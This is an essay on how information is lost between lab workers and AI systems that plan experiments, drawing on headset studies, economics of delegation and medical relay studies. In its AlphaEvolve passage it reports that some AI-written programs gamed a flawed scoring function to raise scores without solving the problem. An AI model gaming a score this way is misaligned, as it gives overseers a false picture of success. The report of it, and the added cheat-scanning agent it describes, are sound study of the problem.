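The robotics company Robot on Rails worked with Red Queen Bio on a robot that could take over the scientists' part. A language model converts a plain-English protocol into actions, a vision system locates the tubes and plates, and a planner works out how to move safely. The robot ran the standard procedure alongside the best one from GPT-5's first round. OpenAI reports that the robot's relative improvement roughly matched the scientists', but that it produced about a tenth as many colonies as they did.

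Suppose the standard procedure gave 100 colonies by hand and the improved one gave 239, while the robot got 10 and 21. The improvement is similar, 2.39-fold by hand and 2.1-fold with the robot, so an AI that received only the robot's ratio would see no evidence that something was wrong with the robot and have no reason to ask why about nine in ten colonies were missing. For someone who needs a great many clones, such as to build a large collection of DNA variants, losing those colonies matters more than the improvement.

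Sending the two counts instead of the ratio would reveal the problem and make the report only one number longer. The case for fuller reports is strongest here because the detail is already in a file, someone left it out for convenience, and a general rule such as "send the counts as well as the ratio" recovers it even if nobody foresees the fault.

### Files, templates and questions

The easiest way to make a report fuller is to upload the raw files. A photograph of the plate, the instrument's output and the temperature log already exist or take seconds to make. They keep details that a summary would leave out, and they let the AI go back to an old experiment with a new question. They can also reveal some departures from the protocol, such as a heating block that never reached 37 °C, but not what happened between instruments, such as while the technician was carrying the tube.

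A structured template deals with a different loss, that of observations the technician made but didn't mention. In the cloudy-mixture example, a field with the options "cloudy", "clear" and "didn't look" would record what her silence left ambiguous. Without the third option, a busy technician who didn't look will tick "clear".

Templates work poorly for clues that nobody expected, such as the yellow circuit boards. They also get longer after every mishap, and people are more likely to fill in a long template without looking.

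The AI can keep the template short by asking questions only when a result needs explaining. If one tube in ten gives five times as many colonies as the rest, the AI might ask whether anything about it was different, or ask for a repeat before building on the result. A question that takes a minute to answer is worth asking if it saves a cycle of one to two days. Even routine notes would have been practical in OpenAI's project, since two minutes on each of the 44 reactions adds up to about an hour and a half.

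All of these methods rely on the technician noticing things, or on an instrument that happened to be recording. If she sets a dial wrongly without realizing it, she will report the wrong setting both in the template and in her answer to the question.

### Sharing the executor's view

An AI that watches video from a camera on the technician's head can catch that mistake. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe APEX, a system they built for a Harvard cleanroom where researchers make microscopic devices. The researcher wears mixed-reality goggles that overlay instructions on her view of the room and send video to a group of AI agents. One agent plans the procedure. A second describes each video frame, a third works out which step she has reached, and a fourth compares her actions with the plan, warns her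 about errors and keeps a time-stamped log.

In one test, the procedure called for 50 watts for 30 seconds, but the user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds, and APEX displayed a warning with the correct settings. Users can also ask APEX about the log afterwards. When one user asked about the timer, APEX answered that she had set it for 30 seconds during step 4 and gave the timestamp in the recording when she began. A typed report would probably have repeated the protocol's setting, even if she had entered a different one.

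APEX instructs the agent that describes the frames not to guess what the user intends. A single image of someone holding a wafer at the door of a machine could show her putting it in or taking it out, so APEX doesn't interpret the image until it has identified the step. Many laboratory notebooks would also benefit from separating observation from interpretation. "Failed, bad enzyme" mixes an observation with a guess, and a reader can't easily tell what was observed.

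Lin and colleagues tested APEX on four staged errors in an etching process: opening the chamber too early, entering the wrong settings, starting before the setup was complete and stopping too soon. It detected them with an average accuracy of 96 percent over five trials of each. Models that received only the current video frame and the list of steps did 26 to 60 percent worse, depending on the error, so much of APEX's advantage came from its record of the procedure so far. Even a good photograph may not be enough for an AI to detect an error if the laboratory doesn't also report what happened before it was taken.

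APEX also helped novices. With only the equipment manual, they failed to complete the etching procedure in the time an expert needed, and when coating a wafer with a thin film, they either produced no continuous film or missed the target thickness by a wide margin. Novices with APEX finished both procedures and got the thickness within range on their first attempt. APEX's guidance drew on recordings of experts at work, aligned with the steps of the written procedure. This is much like the unsticking von Hippel describes, in which transferring an expert's knowledge once takes a lot of effort but lets later users draw on it repeatedly.

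APEX also found suitable settings for a film of a given thickness with 2 measurements, compared with 12 for an exhaustive sweep through the possible settings. The saving seems to come mainly from choosing the next measurement well. The goggles may have contributed little, since the feedback consisted of measured thicknesses, which a person could have typed.

### Smart glasses in a biology laboratory

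*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for biology, built by a team led at Stanford and Princeton. Its glasses weigh less than 85 grams and send clips of five to ten seconds to a server, where a model checks them against the protocol and returns instructions or warnings. General-purpose models scored only about 2 out of 5 at finding errors in such video, so the team trained its own model, which detected over 90 percent of errors in recordings it was not trained on.

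The LabOS team recorded experts modifying cancer cells to produce more of a certain protein, then used LabOS to guide junior scientists through the same work. The juniors reached over 80 percent efficiency. According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, they had trained with LabOS for one week, and Cong said he couldn't tell their results from the experts'. But Cong leads the project, and Cong and colleagues don't describe comparing them with juniors who spent the week learning from a human colleague. Kourosh Darvish, a Toronto automation researcher whom Scientific American asked for an outside opinion, called the direction promising but said the field needs common standards and validation. Stanford's licensing page lists LabOS as a laboratory prototype.

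APEX has had no more independent testing than LabOS. Jia Liu, who supervised the work, co-founded three companies, including one called AIScientists, and several of his co-authors work for the company that developed the goggles' software.

Both projects mainly measured the outbound loss, by checking whether a person carried out a known procedure correctly. The evidence that headsets reduce this loss is encouraging. To measure the inbound loss, someone would have to give one copy of an AI the typed report of an experiment and another copy the headset's record, then compare the next experiments the two propose. Neither team reports such a comparison.

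The closest example comes from the making of a soft brain probe. APEX had planned to float a thin rubbery layer free and transfer it onto the device. The layer proved hard to transfer during fabrication, so APEX changed the plan to use a second material as a carrier. The AI received this information during the work, in time to act on it, whereas a report the next morning would have come too late. But a researcher could have described the same problem in one typed sentence.

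### What the fuller report costs

A richer channel takes up the executor's time. Emergency medicine is a useful comparison because, like some experiments, it can't wait. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, summarises simulations with 35 emergency workers and 11 physicians, in which the workers wore glasses that showed a distant doctor what they saw. Communication broke down less often than by radio, but the calls lasted longer than by phone. The doctors missed some views, and shared visual attention averaged only 55.6 percent. The rest of the team at the scene also overheard less of the exchange, which affected their coordination. According to the survey, nobody measured patient outcomes, so it is unclear whether the better communication justified the longer calls.

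A laboratory also loses something when colleagues can't overhear each other. A technician who describes an odd result aloud may get an answer from someone nearby who has had the same problem. If she instead reports silently to the AI through a headset, the AI gets a better report, but her colleagues don't hear about the result.

Wearing a camera also adds work for the user. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that APEX gets an instrument's state only when the user goes and looks at it, which may interrupt the experiment. They suggest connecting the instruments to a network so that they send their readings directly. The user would still do the handling but would no longer have to relay the readings, which would probably be a better use of everybody's time.

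The volume of video is also a problem. LabOS analyses four frames a second, or 115,200 in an eight-hour day. If a system like this judges a clip every ten seconds and wrongly flags one clip in a hundred, the technician gets about 29 false alarms a day. She will soon start to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

Nobody can review that much video, so it has to be condensed. APEX's agents keep detail about recent and relevant operations and condense the rest, and the log records the equipment readings that matter most to the current step. The AI, rather than the technician, now decides what the summary leaves out. This may well be an improvement, since the AI has the theory of the experiment and doesn't omit details because it is embarrassed or tired of typing. It can also go back to the recording if the laboratory has kept it.

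Recording technicians in this much detail raises privacy concerns. LabOS streams what the wearer sees and hears, and APEX can also track the wearer's hands and eyes. A record detailed enough to show why an experiment failed also shows who was slow, who took shortcuts and what a colleague said at the next bench. Some technicians will refuse to wear the headset, or will take it off when things go wrong, which is when the record would be most useful to the AI. Clear rules against managers using the recordings to assess staff might help, if staff trust that the rules will be followed.

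The laboratory may have secrets to protect. Von Hippel points out that firms routinely let outsiders work on part of a new product, because a part doesn't reveal the whole. A month of video from the bench would show an AI company nearly all of the laboratory's work, far more than a colony count would. Lin and colleagues say that running their models in the cloud makes the data less secure, and they would like future goggles to run the models on the device. LabOS can already send its video to a server in the laboratory, but the laboratory then has to buy and maintain it.

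Finally, a laboratory can only unstick information that somebody arranged to record. Goggles record only what is in front of the wearer, and they don't register a smell or a loose cap. The copy of *Physical Review* on the freshly glued transducers would appear in the video, but probably not in a log organised by the steps of the procedure, because none of the steps includes a journal. To find it, somebody would have to suspect the gluing and go back to the footage. The laboratory may have deleted the footage by then, since storage costs and staff privacy are both good reasons to keep only the log.

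## The case that the person at the bench supplies knowledge the AI lacks

Templates and headsets are meant to carry more information from the bench to the AI, with the technician as the channel. Some people see her instead as a contributor. She knows which freezer runs warm, can tell by looking whether a culture is worth using, and quietly fixes instructions that would not have worked. If much of the useful knowledge is hers, the laboratory may do better to let her make more of the decisions than to collect more data from her.

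### Moving the decision to the information

When sticky information is held in one place, von Hippel expects problem solving to move there, and in his examples it moves to the people doing the work. After ten years of use, one jet engine cost only 30 percent as much to maintain as it had at first, because its users had learned to do the job better. Breeders of hybrid corn worked separately in each locality because the right seed depended on the soil, rainfall, insects and length of the growing season.

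A third example is closer to an AI's position. The economists Mowery and Rosenberg examined the projects that three large research contractors took on between 1900 and 1940. Most needed little knowledge of the client's firm, and Mowery and Rosenberg reasoned that clients had kept the projects that needed more of it in their own laboratories. An AI that advises many laboratories is also an outside contractor, and it is easiest to use on problems that need little local knowledge, such as OpenAI's cloning project.

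*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the classic argument for leaving decisions with the person who has the local knowledge. Hayek was attacking central economic planning. He thought planners noticed only scientific knowledge and forgot "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who fills half-empty steamers makes his living from such knowledge. It can't reach a central authority as statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". A colony count is a statistic of this kind, because it is the same whether eleven colonies are crowded at one edge of the plate or spread evenly over it.

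Hayek thought that the man on the spot also needs to know what is going on elsewhere, and that in a market he gets this from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. An AI could similarly send the technician a note that the temperature has to be right to within a degree but the mixing time hardly matters. She could then decide which step can wait ten minutes without having to learn the theory behind the experiment.

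Hayek's argument is weaker for some laboratories than for others. He accepted that a group of experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, and he thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. The person at the bench has little to decide in a laboratory that runs the same test every week with the same supplies, but matters more when the cells come from a different patient each time.

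In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) turned Hayek's point into a comparison of costs. They call knowledge "specific" if it is expensive to transfer and "general" if it is cheap, which is nearly von Hippel's distinction. An organisation can either transfer the relevant knowledge to the decision-maker or give the right to decide to someone who already has that knowledge. They complain that Hayek never mentioned the cost of transfer, although his argument depends on it, and that he assumed people would use their decision rights properly.

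People often pick up knowledge of particular circumstances without extra effort, while doing something else. A technician who fetches enzymes from a freezer every morning learns how that freezer behaves. To learn the same thing, an AI would need a sensor in the freezer, and it would need more sensors for every other piece of equipment that behaves in its own way.

Handing over decisions can also cause losses, because the person who receives them may have different aims. Jensen and Meckling expect losses from poor information to fall as a firm's chief executive passes a decision down the hierarchy, at least until it reaches the people with the relevant knowledge. They expect losses from differing aims to rise. The decision is best made at the level where the combined losses are smallest. Even there, the firm will make some bad decisions through ignorance and others through self-interest.

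Better communication can support either central or local decisions, as two examples from 1987 in Jensen and Meckling show. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used new technology to send detailed sales information from its shops to headquarters, which then directed the shops day by day and sometimes hour by hour. J.C. Penney, a department-store chain, used satellite television to show goods from its New York buyers to local managers, who knew their customers' tastes and chose what to stock. A camera that lets the AI watch the bench follows the Mrs. Fields approach, while an AI that explains its reasoning to the technician and lets her choose the next step follows J.C. Penney's.

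This does not show that the technician should decide everything. Jensen and Meckling count scientific knowledge as specific too, because it is hard to absorb. They point out that buying a physics book does not give the buyer the knowledge in it. The AI therefore has sticky information of its own, so von Hippel's first pattern, which applies when only one place has such information, does not fit. The economic argument favours giving each decision to whoever holds the relevant knowledge that is hardest to transfer. That may be the AI when choosing which enzyme to try, and the technician when judging whether today's cells are fit to use.

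### When to delegate instead of asking for a report

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, gives a condition for making this choice. A principal has the authority to make a decision, but an agent knows more about it. (An agent here is anyone who acts for somebody else, which differs from Gwern's use of the word.) The principal can ask the agent for a report and then decide, or let the agent decide. Dessein shows that delegating is better as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

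A made-up example in the style of these models shows why. The best incubation time for some cells is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 minutes, and only the technician can tell what it is, by looking at the cells. She wants to go home early, so she prefers a time ten minutes shorter than the best. If she chooses the time, every run is ten minutes too short.

If the AI decides from her report, she has a reason to understate the best time. An AI that knew this might add ten minutes to whatever she reported, but then she would subtract another ten. Exact numbers become useless, and she can only give a rough range, such as "more than 70" or "less than 70". The AI then chooses the middle of that range, which is 85 or 35. She has no reason to lie about the range, because when the best time is exactly 70, she wants 60, which is 25 minutes from either choice. But the AI's typical error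 (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors) is now about 18 minutes, so it would have done better to let her decide.

| Typical error in minutes | She prefers 10 minutes less | She prefers 30 minutes less | She shares the aim but can only say "short" or "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician decides | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| The AI decides after her report | 18 | 29 | 14 |
| The AI decides without a report | 29 | 29 | 29 |

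With a bias of 30 minutes, her reports contain no usable information, and the AI does slightly better by always choosing 50 minutes. The break-even point in this example is a bias of about 29 minutes.

The last column shows stickiness, where the technician is honest but can't put what she sees into words or doesn't have time to. Asking her for a report then adds 14 minutes of error, while delegating to her adds none. Delegation has its clearest advantage here, and this is probably the more common situation in a laboratory, since the technician usually wants the experiment to work.

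The same reasoning can favour Gwern's agent. If sensors let the AI see the cells better than she can, the laboratory should let the AI decide, as long as the AI's aims are close enough to the laboratory's. Stickiness is a reason to put the decision where the information is, whether that is in a person's head or in an instrument file.

A laboratory might compromise by letting the technician choose changes and having the AI approve each one. In Dessein's model, a principal who keeps such a veto is typically worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the two parties' aims are in extreme conflict. A technician who expects a refusal may propose what will pass instead of what she thinks best.

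Giving her the final say over the AI's suggestions may not amount to delegation either, since a technician who picks one of eight protocols an AI has written decides rather little. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which is about AI in managers' decisions, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority and real authority. Real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI that lists the options and describes their trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager still signs off.

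### What laboratories could not learn from paper

The economic argument for letting the technician decide assumes that she knows things that are hard to transfer. The best-known evidence that people at the bench do know such things comes from Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the sapphire measurements. His 1974 paper *The TEA Set* is about British laboratories trying to copy a new carbon dioxide laser developed in Canada. Articles describing the laser were available, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written accounts alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one working. Contact with a go-between who understood the design but hadn't built the laser himself was not enough, and some scientists failed even with a good source.

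An AI that recommends experiments has read the articles but never visited the laboratory, so it is in the position of the British groups that failed. The comparison is limited because Collins studied a few laboratories during the early years of one device, and those with good contacts may also have been more skilled or more persistent. The AI also only has to recognise that its instructions are incomplete, since the technician is the one who has to make the laser work.

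The sapphire case shows what scientists can learn by working alongside an expert. When a member of the Moscow group came to work with physicists in Glasgow, they could watch how he prepared the thread that held the crystal, including drawing it across his nose or behind his ear to pick up a trace of grease. They also learned how long a good measurement takes and how many failures to expect. Collins calls this a second-order measure of skill and thinks scientists should publish it. An AI also needs it to interpret a report of three failed attempts, which would count against the idea if most people succeed on the first try but would be very weak evidence if experts usually need thirty.

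*Sorting Out the FACS* (2014), by William Hines and colleagues, describes a simpler case from biology. Two laboratories on opposite coasts of the United States were studying cells from human breast tissue. Both labelled the cells with fluorescent markers and sorted them one by one with a machine that detects the fluorescence. Their methods, reagents and specimens seemed identical, yet each kept getting its own pattern of results and could not reproduce the other's. They traced the difference by having a researcher from each laboratory work side by side. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously while enzymes broke it down, and the other rocked it gently.

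Any AI that received the two reports would have been comparing two different experiments without knowing it. Each group was stirring the way its laboratory always did and had hidden nothing. But the case is weaker evidence that the person at the bench is irreplaceable. The stirring took no special skill, and once the two groups had found the cause, a line in the protocol was enough to pass it on. They had needed a way to find the cause, and they did not find it by sending fuller reports to a central adviser.

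*When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) offers a loose parallel from economics. It models managers who each know their own local conditions and have to coordinate. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can be best even when coordination matters a great deal. The managers look after their own divisions, so the model is a poor fit for two groups of biologists who wanted the same answer. Still, it adds to the case for protecting the talk between colleagues that a headset can cut off.

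### Oracles that needed their users

Doctors argued about relaying information to a machine long before there were language models. From the 1970s, researchers built diagnostic programs in which the doctor typed in symptoms and test results, answered the program's questions and received a diagnosis. In 1990 Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on one of the most ambitious programs, INTERNIST-1, published an editorial announcing the demise of the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor who can't solve a problem hands all the information to the machine and waits for its answer.

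Miller and Masarie objected that this wasted the doctor's knowledge. She has examined the patient and knows far more about him than she will ever type into the program. She can tell which findings to take seriously and which of its suggestions are absurd. Miller and Masarie wanted programs that a doctor could steer and use for the parts of a problem where she needed help. INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference, worked more like this, and a doctor could use it as an electronic textbook as well as for diagnosis.

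In *Artificial Experts*, also published in 1990, Collins argued more generally that machines seem more capable than they are because their users make up for what the machines lack. His simplest examples involve pocket calculators. Someone who wants to convert a height of five feet nine inches into centimetres has to know to enter 69. The display shows 175.26, and she says "about 175", because nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. The calculator did the multiplication, but she prepared the input and corrected the output, probably without noticing.

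A technician does the same with an AI's instructions. If the protocol calls for 10 millilitres in a tube that holds 1.5, she adds 10 microlitres. If it doesn't mention keeping the enzyme on ice, she does so anyway. She may ignore an early reading because she knows the instrument always drifts for its first few minutes. The experiment then works, and anyone who reads the record will credit the AI's protocol.

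People have to make some repairs even when the AI can see everything that happens. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes computer programs and repeatedly changes them to improve a score. Its experiments run entirely in software, so nobody has to carry them out and report back. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months, and on observations of in-house experts. These experts usually began with a clear goal but left out constraints that they recognised as important only when they saw the first results. Some programs raised the score without solving the problem, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring function wrongly rewarded.

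No sensor would have supplied the missing constraints, because they concerned what the mathematicians wanted, which they often didn't know beforehand. This contribution therefore seems harder to replace than reports of what happened at the bench. But it comes from whoever understands the experiment's purpose, and in many laboratories that is the senior scientist, not the technician. Software can also do some of the checking. Bäuerle and colleagues describe an added AI agent that scans each experiment's set-up for known ways of cheating the score.

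### Interviews with scientists who work with their hands

Current scientists make similar claims about their own work. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on research in fields including nuclear fusion, neuroscience, biochemistry and the study of primates, and who had 2 to 28 years of experience. The interviews usually took place at the interviewee's own bench, where they could point to their tools and act out a procedure. Each interviewee then sketched an ideal AI assistant. Two members of the study team reviewed the transcripts, and the team grouped the findings into themes.

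All 12 had heard of tools like ChatGPT, but they used them mostly at their desks, for programming, planning and writing. They gave three kinds of reason for not using AI in the physical work. The first was how much a mistake could set them back. A neuroscientist who implants sensors in rats' brains said one operation usually takes about eight hours and follows months of training the animal, so he has to weigh the time AI might save against what he would lose if it were wrong. A fusion scientist may get only ten chances at a measurement.

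The workplace was another obstacle. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks from its clean area. The neuroscientist keeps devices out of his experiment room because Wi-Fi might interfere with his electrode recordings, and a primate researcher worries that a bright screen or a spoken question would distract the animals. These restrictions would also rule out many of the cameras and headsets that could replace or enrich a person's report. Not every laboratory has such restrictions, since Lin and colleagues tested their goggles in a Harvard cleanroom. Where they apply, the AI may have only what the scientist remembers when she comes out.

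The interviewees' remaining reason was that AI can't match their knowledge and judgement. A student who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes couldn't get useful help from ChatGPT with a mechanical fault because she couldn't put the robot's movement into words. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and said that others can't. A biochemist said that AI can help her plan small parts of an experiment but not a whole one, because it lacks information about how the work moves between rooms and how long each stage takes.

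Another scientist said that when a pipette falls on the floor, you put down whatever is in your other hand, pick the pipette up, replace it, and wonder whether to change your gloves. People at his workplace had considered automating the placement of fragile clumps of living tissue under a microscope, but decided that people would do it more reliably. Some procedures there are done only once, so training a machine to do them would be a waste.

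These examples differ in how well they support the claim. The robot's movement is sticky only for an AI that has to rely on words, and a video might convey it. The layout of the biochemist's laboratory is easy to write down, although nobody has. The fusion scientist's judgement of whether a measurement is good enough to keep may be harder to transfer. He said there is often no clear right or wrong, and that he has to consider whether the instrument or the surroundings have affected the data.

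Better models may still lack knowledge that nobody ever recorded. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific publishing leaves out much of what laboratory scientists know, so a language model trained on the literature doesn't get it. Journals print conclusions, mostly positive ones, and seldom mention which reagents vary between suppliers or which published protocols need adjustments that nobody has described.

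Their running example is the search for solid materials to carry the charge in batteries. Some recipes regularly produce unwanted by-products that are missing from the published protocol. Some conductivity measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. Several groups may have tried a family of compounds and dropped it without publishing anything, in which case an AI may well recommend it again. Training the model on more papers or letting it search the literature won't help, because the information isn't there. A chemist who has worked with these materials for ten years might know it and tell the AI not to bother.

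Bisht and colleagues also describe an experiment that weakens their case, at least for knowledge of failed experiments. Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model partly on a laboratory's unpublished failed reactions and used it to choose conditions for making new compounds of vanadium and selenium. Its choices did better than those of experienced chemists. The failed reactions were already recorded in the laboratory's notebooks, so someone only had to enter them into a database. Bisht and colleagues, following Polanyi, hold that some of an expert's knowledge can't be put into words, such as the sense that a curve has the wrong shape. The vanadium experiment is a reason to check whether knowledge is impossible to write down or just hasn't been written down before concluding that a machine can't have it.

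### Skilled people as witnesses to their own skill

The interviews are also weak evidence that the scientists' skills are indispensable. People whose jobs might be automated have a reason to emphasise what a machine can't do. Even if they are sincere, they may be wrong, because someone who can't explain how she makes a judgement will find it hard to know how much it improves the result. For example, the model outperformed chemists who would presumably have said that their experience mattered.

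Hou and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Their interviewees were probably more willing than average to use AI, which should if anything have made them less dismissive of it. Most were early in their careers. The researchers could not watch real procedures because the work was too delicate, so they saw only demonstrations and heard descriptions. Most interviewees were judging text-based chatbots, and a complaint that the AI can't see the robot has little bearing on an AI with a camera.

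Several of the same interviewees admitted that they forget steps or lose concentration. One neuroscientist said it is common for people to forget to switch on a recording system and collect no data. A colleague of the biochemist left an incubator door open, which ended the experiment and set the work back by weeks. Nearly all complained about documentation. Some laboratories had shelves of binders that nobody read, and one student admitted that she would rather get on with the work and afterwards can't remember parts of it. When they designed their ideal assistants, many asked for help with memory and note-taking. So these scientists think the AI can't replace what they contribute, but by their own account they are also unreliable reporters.

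Performance would be better evidence than opinion. In OpenAI's project, the robot produced much lower colony counts than people did, a hint that human handling matters, though calibration may explain part of the difference. However, novices wearing APEX's goggles hit the target thickness on their first attempt, which suggests that some expert knowledge can be transferred. A direct test would give the same AI-written protocols to experienced technicians and to careful beginners who follow them literally. If the experts did no better, their repairs to the protocols would add little.

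### When silent repair misleads the AI

Even if the experts did do better, their repairs could harm the AI, because it would be learning from experiments it had not designed. Suppose half of an AI's protocols are sound and work 80 percent of the time, while the other half are flawed and work 20 percent of the time. A technician who follows them to the letter will succeed in half of her runs. When a run succeeds, there is an 80 percent chance that its protocol was sound.

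Suppose she now spots three-quarters of the flawed protocols and fixes them without telling anyone, so that they work as often as the sound ones. Her success rate rises to about 73 percent. But a protocol that succeeds now has only a 55 percent chance of having been sound as the AI wrote it, barely more than the 50 percent the AI started with. An AI that believes she followed its instructions will still put the chance at 80 percent, and will keep recommending protocols that fail when a robot or another colleague follows them exactly.

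If she reports her repairs, the laboratory keeps its higher success rate and the AI gets more information than it would have from literal execution. Her reports show which protocols she had to fix, and when an experiment succeeds without a repair, the protocol is now 94 percent likely to have been sound. She conveys her knowledge through corrections, which are much easier to send than everything she knows about the procedure. This is a strong argument for treating her as a contributor, provided she reports what she changed.

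Some of the technician's corrections will be mistakes. If the AI proposed an unusual temperature on purpose and she changes it to the usual one, the experiment no longer tests what the AI intended. If she notes the change, the AI can explain its reasons and ask for a run at the original temperature. Over time, the notes would also show how often her corrections improved the result, which interviews cannot establish.

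Such notes would not have helped the two laboratories that stirred their tissue differently, because neither thought of its stirring as a choice.

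## How much is lost when people relay what they know

To measure what a relay loses, researchers have to run the same problem twice, giving the AI everything the person knows in one run and only what the person passes on in the other. This is hard to do in a laboratory, because nobody can hand over everything a technician knows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with knowledge that was already written down and giving it to people to pass on.

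### Ten patients on paper

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history. 1,298 people living in the UK each played the patient in up to two scenarios. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

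Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. One group consulted OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Meta's Llama 3 and one Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They checked whether each response named at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had compiled.

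| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share falls from 95 percent to 69 percent when a participant describes the case. This 26-point drop is roughly the inbound loss. The share then falls by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, which is outbound loss because the model had mentioned a relevant condition and the participant didn't use it.

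The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the groups that used one. All four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and no group with a model was right more than 44.2 percent of the time. The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56 percent of cases on average, so their advantage was smaller to begin with than it was for naming conditions.

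A rough calculation shows that participants lost more in relaying the model's answers than in describing the case to it. They kept a relevant condition from at most about half of the conversations that contained one. If they had described the case perfectly but still kept only half, about 48 percent of their answers would have named a relevant condition, compared with 69 percent if they had described it as badly as they did but kept everything useful the model told them.

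The outbound loss is probably smaller in a laboratory. Participants had to choose among the conditions the models mentioned, an average of 2.21 per conversation. Only 34 percent of those were on the doctors' list, and 38.7 percent of the conditions participants listed were right, little better than picking at random. A technician usually gets one protocol, so she has fewer chances to pick the wrong thing, though she may still depart from the protocol. The inbound loss is a better guide to what an AI in a laboratory would miss.

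### What the participants left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other 9, or 30% of the sample, the participant never supplied the missing information. With a sample this small, the true share of such conversations could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

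These omissions can't be due to tacit knowledge. The participants had every fact in front of them in writing, so they didn't have to notice a symptom or find words for it. But they did have to decide which facts to pass on, and someone without medical training can't be sure which ones matter. The headache scenario, for example, also mentions that the student is studying electrical engineering. The model can't easily make up for this, because a participant's silence about a symptom is as ambiguous as the technician's silence in the cloudy-mixture example.

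Some participants also limited the answers they could get from the model. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. One appears to have deliberately held back information so they could later use it to test the model's suggestions.

The models caused part of the first drop, so the participants' omissions don't explain all 26 points. In two of the conversations, the model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

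A real relay could lose more or less than the participants did. They earned £2.25 and had no headache themselves, so they had little reason to be thorough. A technician cares more about her experiment and knows more about it than most people know about medicine. But she has to notice what happened and put it into words, which the doctors had already done for the participants.

### Models that ask for more

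Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. A newer model that interviewed its users the same way might recover much of what they leave out.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an assistant with this purpose, called Wayfinding AI, which asks people for context before it tries to answer their health questions. In a study of 130 people with questions about their own health, participants preferred it to the model it was built from. They rated it more helpful and efficient, and its questions more relevant. But a patient who doesn't know which symptom matters can't tell whether the assistant asked about it. The ratings show that people will accept and even like an AI's questions, but they don't measure whether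 its answers were more accurate.

Models can also do worse as a conversation gets longer. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests them on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions but only 59.0 by the third turn, and Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 47.3. GPT-5's lead over the older GPT-4o shrank from 17 points to about 9. These results suggest that an AI could gain information by asking and still use it badly, though follow-up questions may simply be harder to answer, and the test doesn't measure what the patients left out.

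### When the facts arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects by making sure that every fact got through. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, including programming tasks, database queries and school mathematics, and broke each into fragments. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn.

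In one of the mathematics problems, a boy preparing for a snowball fight makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that reads all this at once can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the fragmented version, the melting is mentioned last, and by then a model may already have answered "three hours" based only on the 20 and the 60.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the facts arrived in pieces. Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the fragments at once as a bulleted list. Performance stayed at 95 percent of the original, so the rewording had done little harm. On the programming tasks, the models' average score was 72 with the original instruction, 66 with the list and 51 with one fragment at a time.

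Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16 percent on average, so the models didn't become much less capable, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that first attempt after receiving the missing facts. Splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to cause this.

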